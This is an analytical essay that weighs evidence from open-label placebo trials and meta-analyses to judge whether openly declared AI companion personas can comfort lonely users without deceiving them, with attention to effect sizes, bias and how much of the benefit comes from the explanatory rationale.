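# Emotional support from openly declared AI personas and the evidence from open-label placebos

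## The question and the background it needs

An open-label placebo is an inert treatment, such as a sugar pill, that a person takes knowing it is inert. Some people feel better after taking one. Something similar seems to happen with chatbots, since people who know they are typing to a machine still report that it comforts them. Placebo researchers have long had to work out how much of a patient's improvement a dummy pill causes, and more recently whether the pill still helps when patients know what it is. Their methods are a natural starting point for anyone who wants to offer comfort through an AI that openly declares what it is.

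Suppose a man who lives alone talks every evening to a companion named Maya. Maya's first message told him that he was talking to an AI system, and he has never doubted it. He types out what happened at work, Maya asks whether his sister ever called back, and he feels less lonely afterwards.

The man is fictional but not unusual. In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) asked people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support when in the day they turned to them. They kept hearing "When I'm alone", often late at night or during insomnia. Participants often began the interview by saying they knew that the chatbot wasn't real and didn't truly think or feel, and then described their relief. Some would have preferred a friend or a mental health professional but did not feel they could get either.

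Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 10% used a chatbot for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks this down by age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over. Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of US adults, but that includes people who use AI for entertainment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily, as the man with Maya does. Use is probably more common among young people. Gault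 (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom used AI as a companion.

The man's relief could have several causes. He might have felt better by bedtime anyway. Putting the day into words might help, whoever or whatever the listener is; Garofalo and Vecchione liken the chatbot to a journal that talks back. Maya's questions might be good ones. Or he might feel, despite what he would tell an interviewer, that somebody who cares how he is is listening. Only this last source of comfort rests on a false belief, so it is the one that honesty should weaken. The more of his relief depends on that belief, the more comfort a designer has to give up to be candid.

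### Why a placebo trial needs people who get nothing

A placebo is an inert substance or procedure. Besides the familiar pills, *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) lists saline injections, sham surgery and verbal interventions. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001), in *Is the Placebo Powerless*, gathered 130 trials that compared a placebo with no treatment, and allowed a conversation to count as a placebo. Because placebos can be verbal, an AI persona is more comparable to a placebo pill than it first appears.

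Researchers distinguish between the placebo response and the placebo effect, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. The placebo response is the whole change in a patient from before the placebo to after it, and the placebo effect is the part of that change the placebo caused. Kirsch, in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, cites a 2018 consensus statement in which 29 placebo researchers endorsed this distinction.

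The rest of the response has other causes. Many complaints fade without treatment, as part of what doctors call the natural history of a condition. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so their next measurement will probably be better even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To measure the placebo effect, researchers need a group of patients who get nothing, so that they can subtract that group's improvement from the placebo group's.

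Kirsch and Guy Sapirstein made this subtraction for antidepressants. Patients on placebo improved 75% as much as patients on the drug, and untreated patients improved 25% as much. If the drug group gained 12 points on a mood scale, the placebo group would have gained 9 and the untreated group 3, which leaves 6 points for the placebo effect and 3 for the drug's own effect. These numbers are rough because the untreated patients came from psychotherapy studies, not the drug trials, and may have differed from the drug-trial patients in other ways.

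An asthma trial that made all its comparisons within one group of 46 patients avoids that weakness. Ted Kaptchuk, a placebo researcher at Harvard Medical School, presented it at a workshop, and *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* gives the results. Patients reported 50% relief with an inhaler containing albuterol (an asthma drug), 45% with a placebo inhaler, 46% with sham acupuncture and 21% with no intervention. The placebo inhaler's effect on reported relief was about 24 percentage points, a little over half of the 45% that patients reported with it.

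However, the amount of air that patients could force out rose by 20.1% with the drug and by about 7.5% under each of the other three conditions, so the placebos had no effect on this measure. Researchers therefore distinguish self-report outcomes, which are what people say about how they feel, from objective outcomes, which are what an instrument or an observer records in their body or behaviour.

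The same reasoning applies to Maya's user. His better mood at bedtime is what placebo researchers call a response. To learn how much of it Maya caused, we would have to compare him with similar people who spent the evening without Maya. His own report is the right measure of whether he feels lonely, but a poor measure of whether he sleeps longer or sees more of his sister.

### Telling the patient

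For most of their history in the clinic, placebos have involved deception, with doctors presenting an inert treatment as active or possibly active. *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice* cites surveys in which between 17% and 80% of doctors had given a purely inert treatment at some time in their careers. The ethical objection is that patients who don't know what a pill is cannot give informed consent to taking it. Doctors had a reason to conceal it, since, as Spille and colleagues note, the profession long assumed that a placebo would not work otherwise.

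An open-label placebo is given without concealment. Staff tell patients clearly that the pill contains no active compound, and in most studies they also explain why it may help anyway, for instance because the body can learn to respond to the act of taking medicine. This explanation is called the rationale, and its claims could be false even when staff are honest about the pill's contents.

In *Nonblind Placebo Trial*, Park and Covi (1965) could find no earlier experiment on whether a placebo works only if neurotic patients don't know they are taking one, so they ran their own. They told 15 psychiatric outpatients with anxiety that the pills were inert and asked them to take the pills for a week. All 14 who did so and came back reported improvement, and the doctors' ratings also improved markedly.

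The result is striking but proves little, because Park and Covi had no untreated group. People who go to a clinic for help with anxiety are likely to feel better a week later through regression to the mean alone. These patients had also had a doctor's attention, which may help by itself. The trial did show that patients will take a pill they know to be inert, and that they can improve while taking it. According to Spille and colleagues, research on the subject then stopped for 45 years, until Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, compared open-label placebo with no treatment in irritable bowel syndrome, giving both groups matched contact with staff.

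### ELIZA

Nine months after Park and Covi's report, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the first chatbot, ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around that word and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed a sentence beginning "I am", it could answer "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the user's words, whatever they meant. When it found no keyword, it used a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

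Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements back as questions. The choice was shrewd because a patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. Users who make the same assumption about the program attribute understanding to it, and so keep what Weizenbaum called a "sense of being heard and understood". Researchers now study much the same thing under the name "feeling heard", the sense that whoever responds understands, validates and values you.

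IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that students and colleagues told the program about problems in their lives and relationships while Weizenbaum looked on, and that their sense of intimacy persisted after he explained how it worked and that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted that he leave the room so she could use it in private.

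This is even weaker evidence than Park and Covi's trial, because nobody measured whether the users felt better afterwards. Not all of them knew that ELIZA was a program, since Weizenbaum mentions subjects who were very hard to convince that it was not human. The secretary's case is more instructive because she, of all people, did know. But a user could know that ELIZA was a program without knowing how little it did. Weizenbaum wrote that one of its main objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding".

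### Personas, labels and human likeness

A persona is a stable name, character and manner of speaking that an AI system presents to a user. ELIZA's therapist was an early example, and one system can present many personas. Maya is a disclosed persona because the man has been told plainly that it is an AI system. An AI label is a statement that a message comes from an AI or that a conversation partner is one. Because a label can be true or false, experimenters can attach different labels to the same message and see how much of the comfort depends on where the reader thinks the message came from.

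Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Users do some of this unprompted, as ELIZA's users did, and designers can encourage it. Kirk and colleagues list the cues that encourage it in current AI models: expressions of personality, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They group these cues with gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user, which build a bond over time, and call the combination relationship-seeking behaviour. They scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and found that scores rose by almost a point a year.

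An AI label does not remove these cues. Maya can tell the man on Monday that it is an AI and still say on Tuesday that it missed him.

Park and Covi also told their patients that the treatment had no active ingredient, whereas the man learns from the label only that he is not talking to a person. This leaves open whether the conversation is useful, since a good question about his sister may help him whoever or whatever asks it. But a bare label comes without a rationale, an explanation of why talking to something like Maya might do him good.

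### Three questions in one

Whether a declared persona can give emotional support without deceiving anyone depends on both how people feel and what they believe. A person can feel supported while still believing something false about the persona, so it is better to ask about feelings and beliefs separately.

A study can test whether a benefit remains after disclosure by comparing people who talk to a disclosed AI persona with people who talk to none. Comparing the same conversation with and without the AI label measures something different, which is how much the label reduces the benefit. A label might remove a third of the relief and still leave a worthwhile benefit, or it might remove nothing because the conversation gave no relief in the first place.

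*Is the benefit large and lasting enough to matter?* Researchers usually express the size of a benefit as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with a persona end up 3 points less lonely than people without one, the SMD is 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. The SMD doesn't measure how long the difference will last. Maya's appeal might wear off with its novelty, or the man might feel better every evening but still be as lonely in spring as he was in autumn.

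*Does disclosure remove the deception?* If deceiving someone means, roughly, causing them to believe something false, then the label addresses one such belief, that Maya is a person. The man may have other false beliefs, for example that Maya worries about him between conversations. How much a persona helps people doesn't show whether it deceives them, since it could mislead them and still help a great deal, or be honest and useless. In 1966, Weizenbaum imagined a subject who knows from the start that the partner is a machine, and asked what the conversation itself would lead that person to believe about it.

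## Estimating how much benefit survives when the placebo is declared

A sugar pill contains no drug and cannot ask a good question, as Maya can. If people who know this still feel better for taking it, the benefit must come from taking it or from what accompanies it, such as the explanation and the attention of staff. Open-label placebo trials therefore give a rough idea of how much a declared treatment can help when it has no useful content of its own.

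### Irritable bowel syndrome

In the 2010 trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues, the untreated patients got as much attention as the treated ones. The researchers recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbs the bowels, through advertisements for "a novel mind-body management study of IBS". A doctor or nurse practitioner met each patient for about half an hour and spent half of that time explaining that the placebo effect is powerful; that the body can respond to pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell; that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary; and that taking the pills faithfully is critical. Patients learned which group they were in only after this explanation. Thirty-seven were given a bottle marked "placebo pills" and 43 nothing. Both groups came back after 11 days and again after 21.

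At the end, 22 of the 37 placebo patients (59%) said they had had adequate relief over the past week, compared with 15 of the 43 untreated patients (35%). The difference is about 25 percentage points, so for every four people who take the pills, about one more reports adequate relief than would have without them. Doctors call this figure the number needed to treat (1 ÷ 0.25 = 4). With only 80 patients, it is very imprecise. The counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly 3 to 46 percentage points, so the number needed to treat could be as low as 2 or as high as 30.

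Adequate relief was a secondary outcome. For the primary outcome, patients compared their symptoms with how they had felt before the trial, on a seven-point scale where 4 means no change and 5 means slightly improved. The placebo group averaged 5.0 and the untreated group 3.9, an SMD of 0.79. Researchers conventionally call an effect of that size large, but here it is about the difference between "no change" and "slightly improved". On a symptom severity scale from 0 to 500, placebo patients improved by 92 points and untreated patients by 46, an SMD of 0.53. Quality of life also improved more with placebo, but chance could explain the difference.

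The patients seem to have understood what they were taking. When the researchers asked what was in the pills, 22 of the 29 who answered wrote sugar, flour, calcium or nothing. Five did not know, one called the pills a "symbolic reminder" and one suspected they were a test medication.

Kaptchuk's trial had no group that took placebos without knowing it, so it could not show how much of the usual placebo effect survived disclosure. Anthony Lembo, a gastroenterologist who had seen patients in that trial, later led a larger one with such a group. *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (2021) reports on 262 adults over six weeks. One group took open-label placebos, another took no pills, and a third took placebos from bottles labelled "double-blind placebo or peppermint oil". Neither the participants in the third group nor the research team knew which of the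 two the bottles contained, according to a press release from Lembo's hospital published by Medical Xpress (2021).

On the 500-point severity scale, the open-label group improved by 90.6 points, the double-blind group by 100.3 and the group without pills by 52.3. The open-label placebo therefore improved scores by about 38 points more than no pills (SMD 0.43), somewhat less than the 46 points in the first trial. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, about 70% of people in each placebo group improved by at least 50 points, which is enough for a patient to notice, compared with 54% of those without pills. About 30% in each placebo group improved by at least 150 points, compared with 12% without pills. The number needed to treat was about six for both thresholds.

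These data don't establish the press release's headline claim that the open placebo is as good as the concealed one. The double-blind group did about 10 points better, and although that difference was not statistically significant, the published figures imply a confidence interval of very roughly −17 to 37 points. The trial is therefore compatible with disclosure not reducing the benefit at all or, at the top of that range, halving it. The trial also didn't test telling patients that the placebo was a real drug, since the double-blind patients knew that they might be taking a placebo.

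### Back pain and migraine

Irritable bowel syndrome has no good objective measure, so trials in other conditions are needed to see what open-label placebos leave unchanged. Chronic back pain is useful because researchers can ask patients how much it hurts and also watch them bend, though few have done both. Borg, Gedin and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta analysis of open label placebo effects*, looked for trials in chronic back and knee pain that included physical tests such as climbing stairs or getting up from a chair. Four of the seven papers they found had such tests, and the tests differed too much to combine.

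The first trial of open-label placebos for back pain, which Portuguese researchers ran with 83 patients over three weeks, reported larger reductions in pain than later trials have. *Placebo effects in low back pain*, a review, reports that even in that trial the patients who took placebos were not significantly less bothered by their pain than the others. A 2019 German trial of 127 patients found a smaller reduction in pain and no change in how the spine moved.

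Ashar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, tested an injection rather than a pill. About half of the 101 participants went to an orthopaedic centre, watched two videos on how placebos can relieve pain, talked to a sympathetic doctor, changed into a gown and received a single injection of salt water where their back hurt most. The others continued their usual care. A month later, pain in the injection group was 0.61 points lower relative to usual care, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers call this effect modest but comparable to that of standard treatments such as anti-inflammatory drugs.

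The effect looks smaller still when measured by how many patients improved. Pain fell by at least 30% in 20 of the 44 injected patients who came back and in 18 of the 47 usual-care patients who did, so about 14 people would need the injection for one more to get that much relief. Pain also interfered less with the injected patients' daily lives, but at one month their depression, anger and sleep had not measurably improved. Differences in mood and sleep appeared only later in the year, as the difference in pain faded. The usual-care group had no videos and no visit to the doctor, so the trial measured the combined effect of the videos, the visit and the injection, which was a small part of what the patients received.

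*Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial for this question. In it, 120 patients at two German headache centres continued their usual care for three months. All watched a video about open-label placebos. Each then received a box containing either 168 placebo tablets or a note saying that they were in the control group and didn't need to do anything further.

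The tablets did not significantly reduce the number of days with headache, the primary outcome. The median fell from 7.5 days a month to 6 with placebo and from 8 to 7 without. The tablets also did not significantly change the number of migraine days, average pain intensity, the number of days on which patients took rescue medication, or mental quality of life. But patients on placebo reported less disability from pain (an SMD of 0.53) and better physical quality of life (0.47).

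Asked for their overall impression, 47% of the placebo group said they had improved, against 24% of the control group. That difference would give a number needed to treat of between four and five, about the same as in the first bowel trial. But over the same month, headache days halved in 16 patients in each of these groups, which would give a number needed to treat of more than 50.

The trial fell short of its planned 150 patients, so it could have missed a small reduction in headache days. Secondary outcomes are also harder to trust when the primary one fails, since a researcher who measures a dozen things will often find that some improve by chance. Kleine-Borgmann and his colleagues corrected for this statistically but still advise caution.

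### Sixty trials together

No single trial here is large enough to give a reliable figure, but a meta-analysis can combine many trials into one weighted average. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants. The control groups received no treatment, their usual treatment, a place on a waiting list or a disguised placebo. The overall standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.35.

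If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an SMD of 0.35 puts about 64% of treated people above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. It also means that a randomly chosen treated person will be better off than a randomly chosen untreated person about 60% of the time. Neither figure is the share of people the placebo helps, which cannot be calculated from an average.

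| What Fendel and colleagues combined | SMD (95% confidence interval) | Treated people above the control average |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.44) | 64% |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.57) | 68% |
| Generally healthy people | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.42) | 61% |
| Self-report outcomes | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) | 65% |
| Objective outcomes | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) | 54% |

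The effect on objective outcomes is not statistically significant, and it is significantly smaller than the effect on self-report. The migraine trial showed the same pattern, as did the asthma trial in the previous section, where placebo inhalers made patients feel better without opening their airways. The lack of statistical significance may be partly due to limited data, since there were only 17 comparisons with objective outcomes, and these mixed wound healing and blood pressure with cognitive test scores.

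Patients gained more than healthy people. Fendel and colleagues suggest this is because patients have more room to improve and took their placebos for longer, 23.5 days on average against 5.5. The difference may also reflect what the researchers measured. Of the 66 objective outcomes in the 60 trials, 61 came from healthy people, and because these outcomes rarely change, they will have lowered the average benefit for healthy people. This also leaves little evidence of how open-label placebos affect objective outcomes in patients.

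The man who talks to Maya falls somewhere between these populations, because he has no diagnosis but isn't a contented student volunteer either. One trial in the review found that placebos improved well-being only in people who started with below-average well-being, which would put him closer to the patients.

Many of the trials in healthy people concerned emotions. Researchers showed volunteers distressing pictures or made them feel sad, guilty or excluded, and then tested whether an open-label placebo reduced their distress. Three trials treated patients with major depression. Loneliness is not among the conditions that Fendel and colleagues list, and results from an hour of sadness in a laboratory are weak evidence about people who have lived alone for months.

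The effect also varies a good deal around the average of 0.35. Fendel and colleagues calculate a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would lie in a new setting, and it runs from −0.17 to 0.87. The next open-label placebo might therefore do slight harm, nothing or a great deal of good. The interval is much narrower for patients, from 0.35 to 0.58, and wider for healthy people, from −0.33 to 0.91. An AI persona would be a setting unlike any of those studied, so the wide overall interval is a better guide for its designer than the average.

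### What could be inflating the figure

Estimates have fallen as evidence has accumulated. Meta-analyses of patients published in 2017 and 2021 found SMDs of 0.88 and 0.72, and the comparable figure is now 0.47. Fendel and colleagues think that researchers published striking results before disappointing ones, and that the early trials were weaker. Excluding trials at high risk of bias lowered the 2021 estimate to 0.49. A separate 2023 review found an SMD of 0.46 for placebo pills compared with no treatment. These reviews share many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the steepest part of the decline may be over.

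Most of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and half lasted a week or less. Small trials tend to report larger effects, partly because those that find little effect are more likely to go unpublished. A standard test for this found no sign of missing trials, but adding estimates of the results that seemed to be missing lowered the overall effect estimate from 0.35 to 0.28. Fendel and colleagues also note that several trials come from the same research groups, and call for studies by teams with less allegiance to open-label placebos. Kaptchuk, for example, co-authored both bowel trials and the injection trial.

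#### The people who get nothing

Maher, Traeger and colleagues (2021), in *Placebos in clinical care*, object to how the trials treat their control groups. Staff explain at length to all participants why placebos work, then tell half of them they won't get one. Those participants may feel let down and rate their symptoms as worse than they otherwise would, which would make the placebo look more effective than it is. The patient in Essen who opened a cardboard box and found a note instead of tablets is a fair example.

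Kaptchuk and his colleagues asked their untreated patients whether they were disappointed, and 29 of the 38 who answered said no. Even the nine who admitted some disappointment wrote warmly about the staff. These answers are reassuring, but patients who like their doctor may not want to tell the doctor's team that they feel cheated. The symptom scores are better evidence. Untreated patients improved by 46 points in the first bowel trial and 52 in the second, so disappointment did not make them worse overall, although it may have limited their improvement.

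In seven comparisons in the meta-analysis, the controls received the same pill or spray as the placebo group but with a technical explanation that had nothing to do with feeling better, so they had no reason to feel left out. If disappointment produced most of the benefit, the benefit should have been smaller here, but the SMD was 0.50, against 0.29 in comparisons with no treatment. The difference between types of control group was not statistically significant, so it does not show that disguised placebos make a better comparison. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that disappointment explains the effect. The 2023 review, however, found that open-label placebos did not outperform usual treatment in patients.

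Maher and colleagues also find the size of the effect suspicious. The 2021 estimate of 0.72 was about three times what Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche had found for concealed placebos in an update of the review described in the previous section. This makes little sense to them if placebos work through expectation, because people who know a pill is inert ought to expect less of it than people who think it might be a drug. Expectation did seem to matter in the concealed trials, where the effect was 0.39 when researchers had wrongly told patients that nobody would get a placebo and 0.19 when patients knew they might get one.

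Kaptchuk and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own trial, where 59% of patients reported adequate relief, compared with the 30–40% who typically respond to placebos in drug trials for the same condition. They speculated that patients who are sure of getting the treatment under study may respond better than those who have an even chance of getting a placebo instead. Lembo's trial counts against this, because it gave open-label and double-blind placebos to similar patients and the open-label placebo did no better. The simpler explanation is that trials of open-label placebos differ from drug trials in many ways, including whom they recruit and how enthusiastically staff talk about placebos. There is also less to explain now that the estimate for patients is 0.47.

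#### A relaxed rule

Using a standard tool for judging risk of bias, Fendel and colleagues rated two of the 60 trials as low risk, 46 as "some concerns" and 12 as high risk. These ratings are more lenient than the tool's standard rules would have produced. One of the tool's questions is whether knowing which treatment they received is likely to have influenced how people assessed the outcome. In an open-label trial with self-reported outcomes, the answer is nearly always yes, because patients know what they took and assess the outcome themselves. When this was the only reason to rate a trial's outcome measurement as high risk, the reviewers changed that rating to "some concerns", as earlier reviews of open-label placebos had done.

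They say they made the change because every trial would otherwise have been rated at high risk of bias, and the ratings could not have distinguished careful trials from careless ones. That is a sensible reason to use a second scale, but it doesn't make the trials less biased, and all of them would still be at high risk on the original scale.

The reviewers also argue that the effect of knowing about the treatment cannot be separated from the placebo effect itself, because an open-label placebo is supposed to work by creating an expectation. Knowing that you have taken something may make your stomach hurt less, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It may also lead you to report less pain when your stomach hurts as much as before, which is bias. The reviewers are right that these trials cannot tell the two apart, but they are wrong to find this reassuring, because some of the estimated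 benefit may be bias.

A rating of "some concerns" therefore means only that a trial had no worse problem than the one they all share. The reviewers also recalculated the average without the 12 high-risk trials and got 0.32, so missing data and faulty randomisation don't account for most of the effect. Biased reporting still could, because the remaining trials are just as open to it.

### Feeling better or saying so

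It is unclear how much of the 0.39 for self-report is relief and how much is a habit of giving kind answers. Kaptchuk and colleagues list "wishing to please the experimenter" among the limitations of their trial and concede that nobody can eliminate it when patients know what they are taking. Patients who have heard a friendly doctor explain how well placebos work, and have then taken capsules for three weeks, may feel obliged to report some improvement.

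The migraine trial fits both interpretations. Patients recorded their own headaches in a diary, so a general wish to please should also have reduced the number of headache days they reported, and that number did not measurably fall. But people find it easier to be generous when answering a vague question than a concrete one. Someone who had a headache on Tuesday will write it down, and may still say after three months that things have improved on the whole. On this view, the placebo changed little besides the patients' overall assessments.

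The researchers think that the placebo changed how much the headaches burdened people. *Beyond concealment*, a later commentary by Kleine‐Borgmann, Schmidt and Bingel (2026), argues that disability and quality of life are meaningful outcomes in their own right, and that headache specialists already debate whether counting attacks captures what patients suffer. The disability questionnaire supports their view to some extent, because it measures how far pain disrupts a patient's life, which is more definite than an overall impression. A patient who has as many headaches as before but whose life is less disrupted by them has still benefited.

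There is now a little physiological evidence that could help decide between these views. Ashar and colleagues scanned the brains of their back pain patients while inflating a balloon under their backs to cause pain. Compared with usual care, the placebo group showed less activity in the thalamus, which relays pain signals, and more in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps regulate pain. These differences don't settle the question, because people who think differently about their pain may show different brain activity whether or not it hurts less. Ashar and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, partly cancelled the relief from an open-label placebo. This is stronger evidence, since there is no obvious reason why blocking opioids would make people less likely to report relief out of politeness.

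Two trials from 2026 come closer to emotional distress. Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge (2026), in *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress*, recruited 134 healthy students who were about to take an oral exam and gave half of them two placebo pills a day for four weeks. Hair stores cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, and grows about a centimetre a month, so the centimetre closest to the scalp records the past month's cortisol. Cortisol fell in the placebo group relative to the controls, and those students also reported less distress. The same team repeated the experiment with 202 students and reports, in *Dispositional optimism and open‐label placebo responses in hair cortisol concentrations*, that cortisol and distress were again lower with placebo.

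These results are hard to explain as politeness, because students can't lower their hair cortisol at will to please a researcher. The results came too late for the meta-analysis by Fendel and colleagues, which covers trials up to November 2023, and may eventually raise its estimate for objective outcomes. For now they call for caution, partly because one team ran both trials. In the first trial, the cortisol analysis also left out four students with extreme values and adjusted for ten other variables, from body mass index to how often the students washed their hair. Such adjustments are normal in research on hair cortisol, but they make a chance finding more likely than a simple comparison would.

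Earlier studies of cortisol in saliva had mixed results, and a pilot trial published in March 2026 found no effect. In *The effect of open-label placebo on anxiety, cortisol, and pain levels*, 47 children aged 8 to 14 were about to have blood drawn, and some of them first watched a video about a placebo juice and drank it. Their anxiety, pain and salivary cortisol were no lower than the other children's. A single drink before a needle is a much briefer treatment than a month of pills, and 47 children are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the pilot shows that studies do not always find a placebo effect on distress, even in self-reports.

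The evidence overall suggests that some of the relief is real, but nobody can yet say how much. This uncertainty is dangerous for asthma, because a patient who feels fine while his airways are tight may not use the inhaler that works. Loneliness and distress are different because they consist mostly of how a person feels.

The man who talks to Maya can still give a misleading answer. He knows whether he has a companion, so a trial of a persona has the same weakness as a trial of an open-label pill. If he has grown fond of Maya, he may say it helps partly out of loyalty, as a patient might for a kind doctor. If he does feel less lonely, he may also feel less need to ring his sister, but a loneliness questionnaire would still record a success.

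## Deciding which of the placebo's ingredients a persona shares

A patient in an open-label placebo trial gets a friendly explanation as well as a pill. If her relief comes from the explanation or the friendliness, a persona such as Maya could offer something similar. If it comes from swallowing the pill, the designer of a persona can learn little from placebo trials.

Blease, Bernstein and Locher (2019), in *Open-label placebo clinical trials*, argue that the early trials could not separate these causes. Twelve of the 14 trials they list compared patients who received the whole package with patients who received no placebo. To isolate one ingredient, researchers must give it to only one group and keep everything else equal. For the pill, Blease and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes that all contain an explanation that placebo pills, or regular meetings with a supportive person, can produce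 placebo effects. Only half would also contain instructions to take pills. Trials that isolate an ingredient are still rare, and in those trials researchers have tested the explanation best.

### What patients hear about the pill

Many later trials reused the four discussion points that Kaptchuk's patients heard. Locher, Buergler and colleagues (2021), in *Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale*, describe the purpose of each:

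- *The placebo effect is powerful.* This counters the stigma of placebos by telling patients how well people do on them in drug trials.
- *The body can respond automatically, like Pavlov's dogs.* This offers patients a mechanism, conditioning, that doesn't depend on belief.
- *A positive attitude helps but is not necessary.* Sceptics can take part without pretending to be convinced.
- *Taking the pills faithfully is critical.* In drug trials, sticking to a treatment affects how well it works.

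A patient who hears all this should expect some improvement. That expectation may change the symptom itself, for instance if the body releases its own opioids and dulls the pain. It may also change how the patient lives with the symptom, since someone who expects a calmer stomach may worry less about eating.

Fendel and colleagues sorted their trials by whether the explanation included at least one of the four points or something similar. The 55 comparisons with a persuasive rationale had an average SMD of 0.38, and the eight without one averaged 0.11. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in seven even if the rationale made no difference. The reviewers still conclude that the rationale mattered, partly because the benefit was significant with it and not without it. That doesn't follow, because the trials without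 a persuasive rationale had only 423 participants and their confidence interval (−0.25 to 0.46) includes 0.38.

An earlier review, *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population in open-label placebo effects* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023), found a clearer difference. It used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons between treatments. Open-label pills helped patients more, by an SMD of 0.49, when researchers had tried to raise their expectations. In experiments on healthy people, placebos given without any such attempt did worse than no treatment. Each of these findings depends on only two trials of unexplained placebos. Buergler and colleagues suggest that people given a placebo without a reason for it may feel that nobody is taking them seriously.

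#### Premenstrual syndrome

A Swiss trial directly tested the effect of the explanation. Frey Nascimento, Gaab and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of open-label placebos for premenstrual syndrome*, randomised 150 women to three groups of 50. One group continued with usual care alone. The other two also took two placebo pills a day for six weeks, but only one of these groups heard why the pills might help.

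By the third menstrual cycle, women who took explained pills had less intense symptoms than women who received usual care (standardized mean difference 0.90) or took unexplained pills (0.55). Unexplained pills did somewhat better than usual care (0.35), but that difference could be due to chance. Symptoms also interfered less with daily life in women who took explained pills than in those who received usual care (0.55) or took unexplained pills (0.48), so the pills alone contributed almost nothing to this improvement. BMJ Group's *Premenstrual syndrome (PMS) symptoms eased after taking open-label placebos* gives the reductions in symptom intensity as 79% with explained pills, 50% with unexplained pills and 33% with usual care.

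At face value, the explanation produced about 60% of the benefit in symptom intensity and the pills produced the rest. This split is very uncertain, because the published figures are compatible with the unexplained pills having no effect or nearly the full effect. The women reported their own symptoms, and the researchers' advertisement for a treatment free of side effects may have attracted people unhappy with their existing treatment. The explanation may also have worked indirectly. Blease and colleagues point out that a good explanation can make the person who gives it seem more competent and caring.

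#### An explanation for Maya

Labeling a persona as an AI without explaining why talking to it might help resembles giving a placebo without a rationale. A designer could add an explanation, for example that many people find it easier to think about a bad day once they have put it into words, and that questions help them do so.

The explanation given with placebo pills would need more than light editing to suit a persona. Placebo researchers usually give a medical explanation, and Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues (2019) note in *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* that little is known about placebos given with a psychological one. Patients may not think in the researchers' terms anyway. Locher and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a heat-pain experiment in which an openly inert cream, given with a rationale, had reduced pain ratings about as well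 as a cream presented as a painkiller. Few mentioned anything like conditioning. Most credited an open mind or a positive attitude, and some mentioned trust in the doctor or investigator. Many doubted that a placebo could work without deception, and some thought only that it was worth a try.

Open-label placebos can apparently help even when the explanation given with them is modest. Kaptchuk's patients heard that placebo pills had "been shown in rigorous clinical testing to produce significant mind-body self-healing processes". In a later trial for fatigue after cancer, staff admitted that they didn't know whether open-label placebos worked for that condition. The script appears in *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials*, and Blease and colleagues count the trial among those that reported a benefit.

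### Learned responses

Pavlov's dogs salivated at the bell because food had often followed it. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* tells the story of a wartime nurse in Italy who ran short of morphine and gave some patients salt water in place of a scheduled injection. Later experiments confirmed that this can work. After repeated doses of the real drug, an injection without it can prompt the body to release some of its own painkillers.

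Some researchers first pair the open-label placebo with a real drug, a method called conditioning. Two of the trials that Fendel and colleagues reviewed used conditioning to try to reduce patients' need for opioids after surgery. In the network meta-analysis, conditioned pills did better than usual treatment (SMD 0.58), while ordinary open-label pills did not. Buergler and colleagues warn that the result for conditioned pills comes from just two studies.

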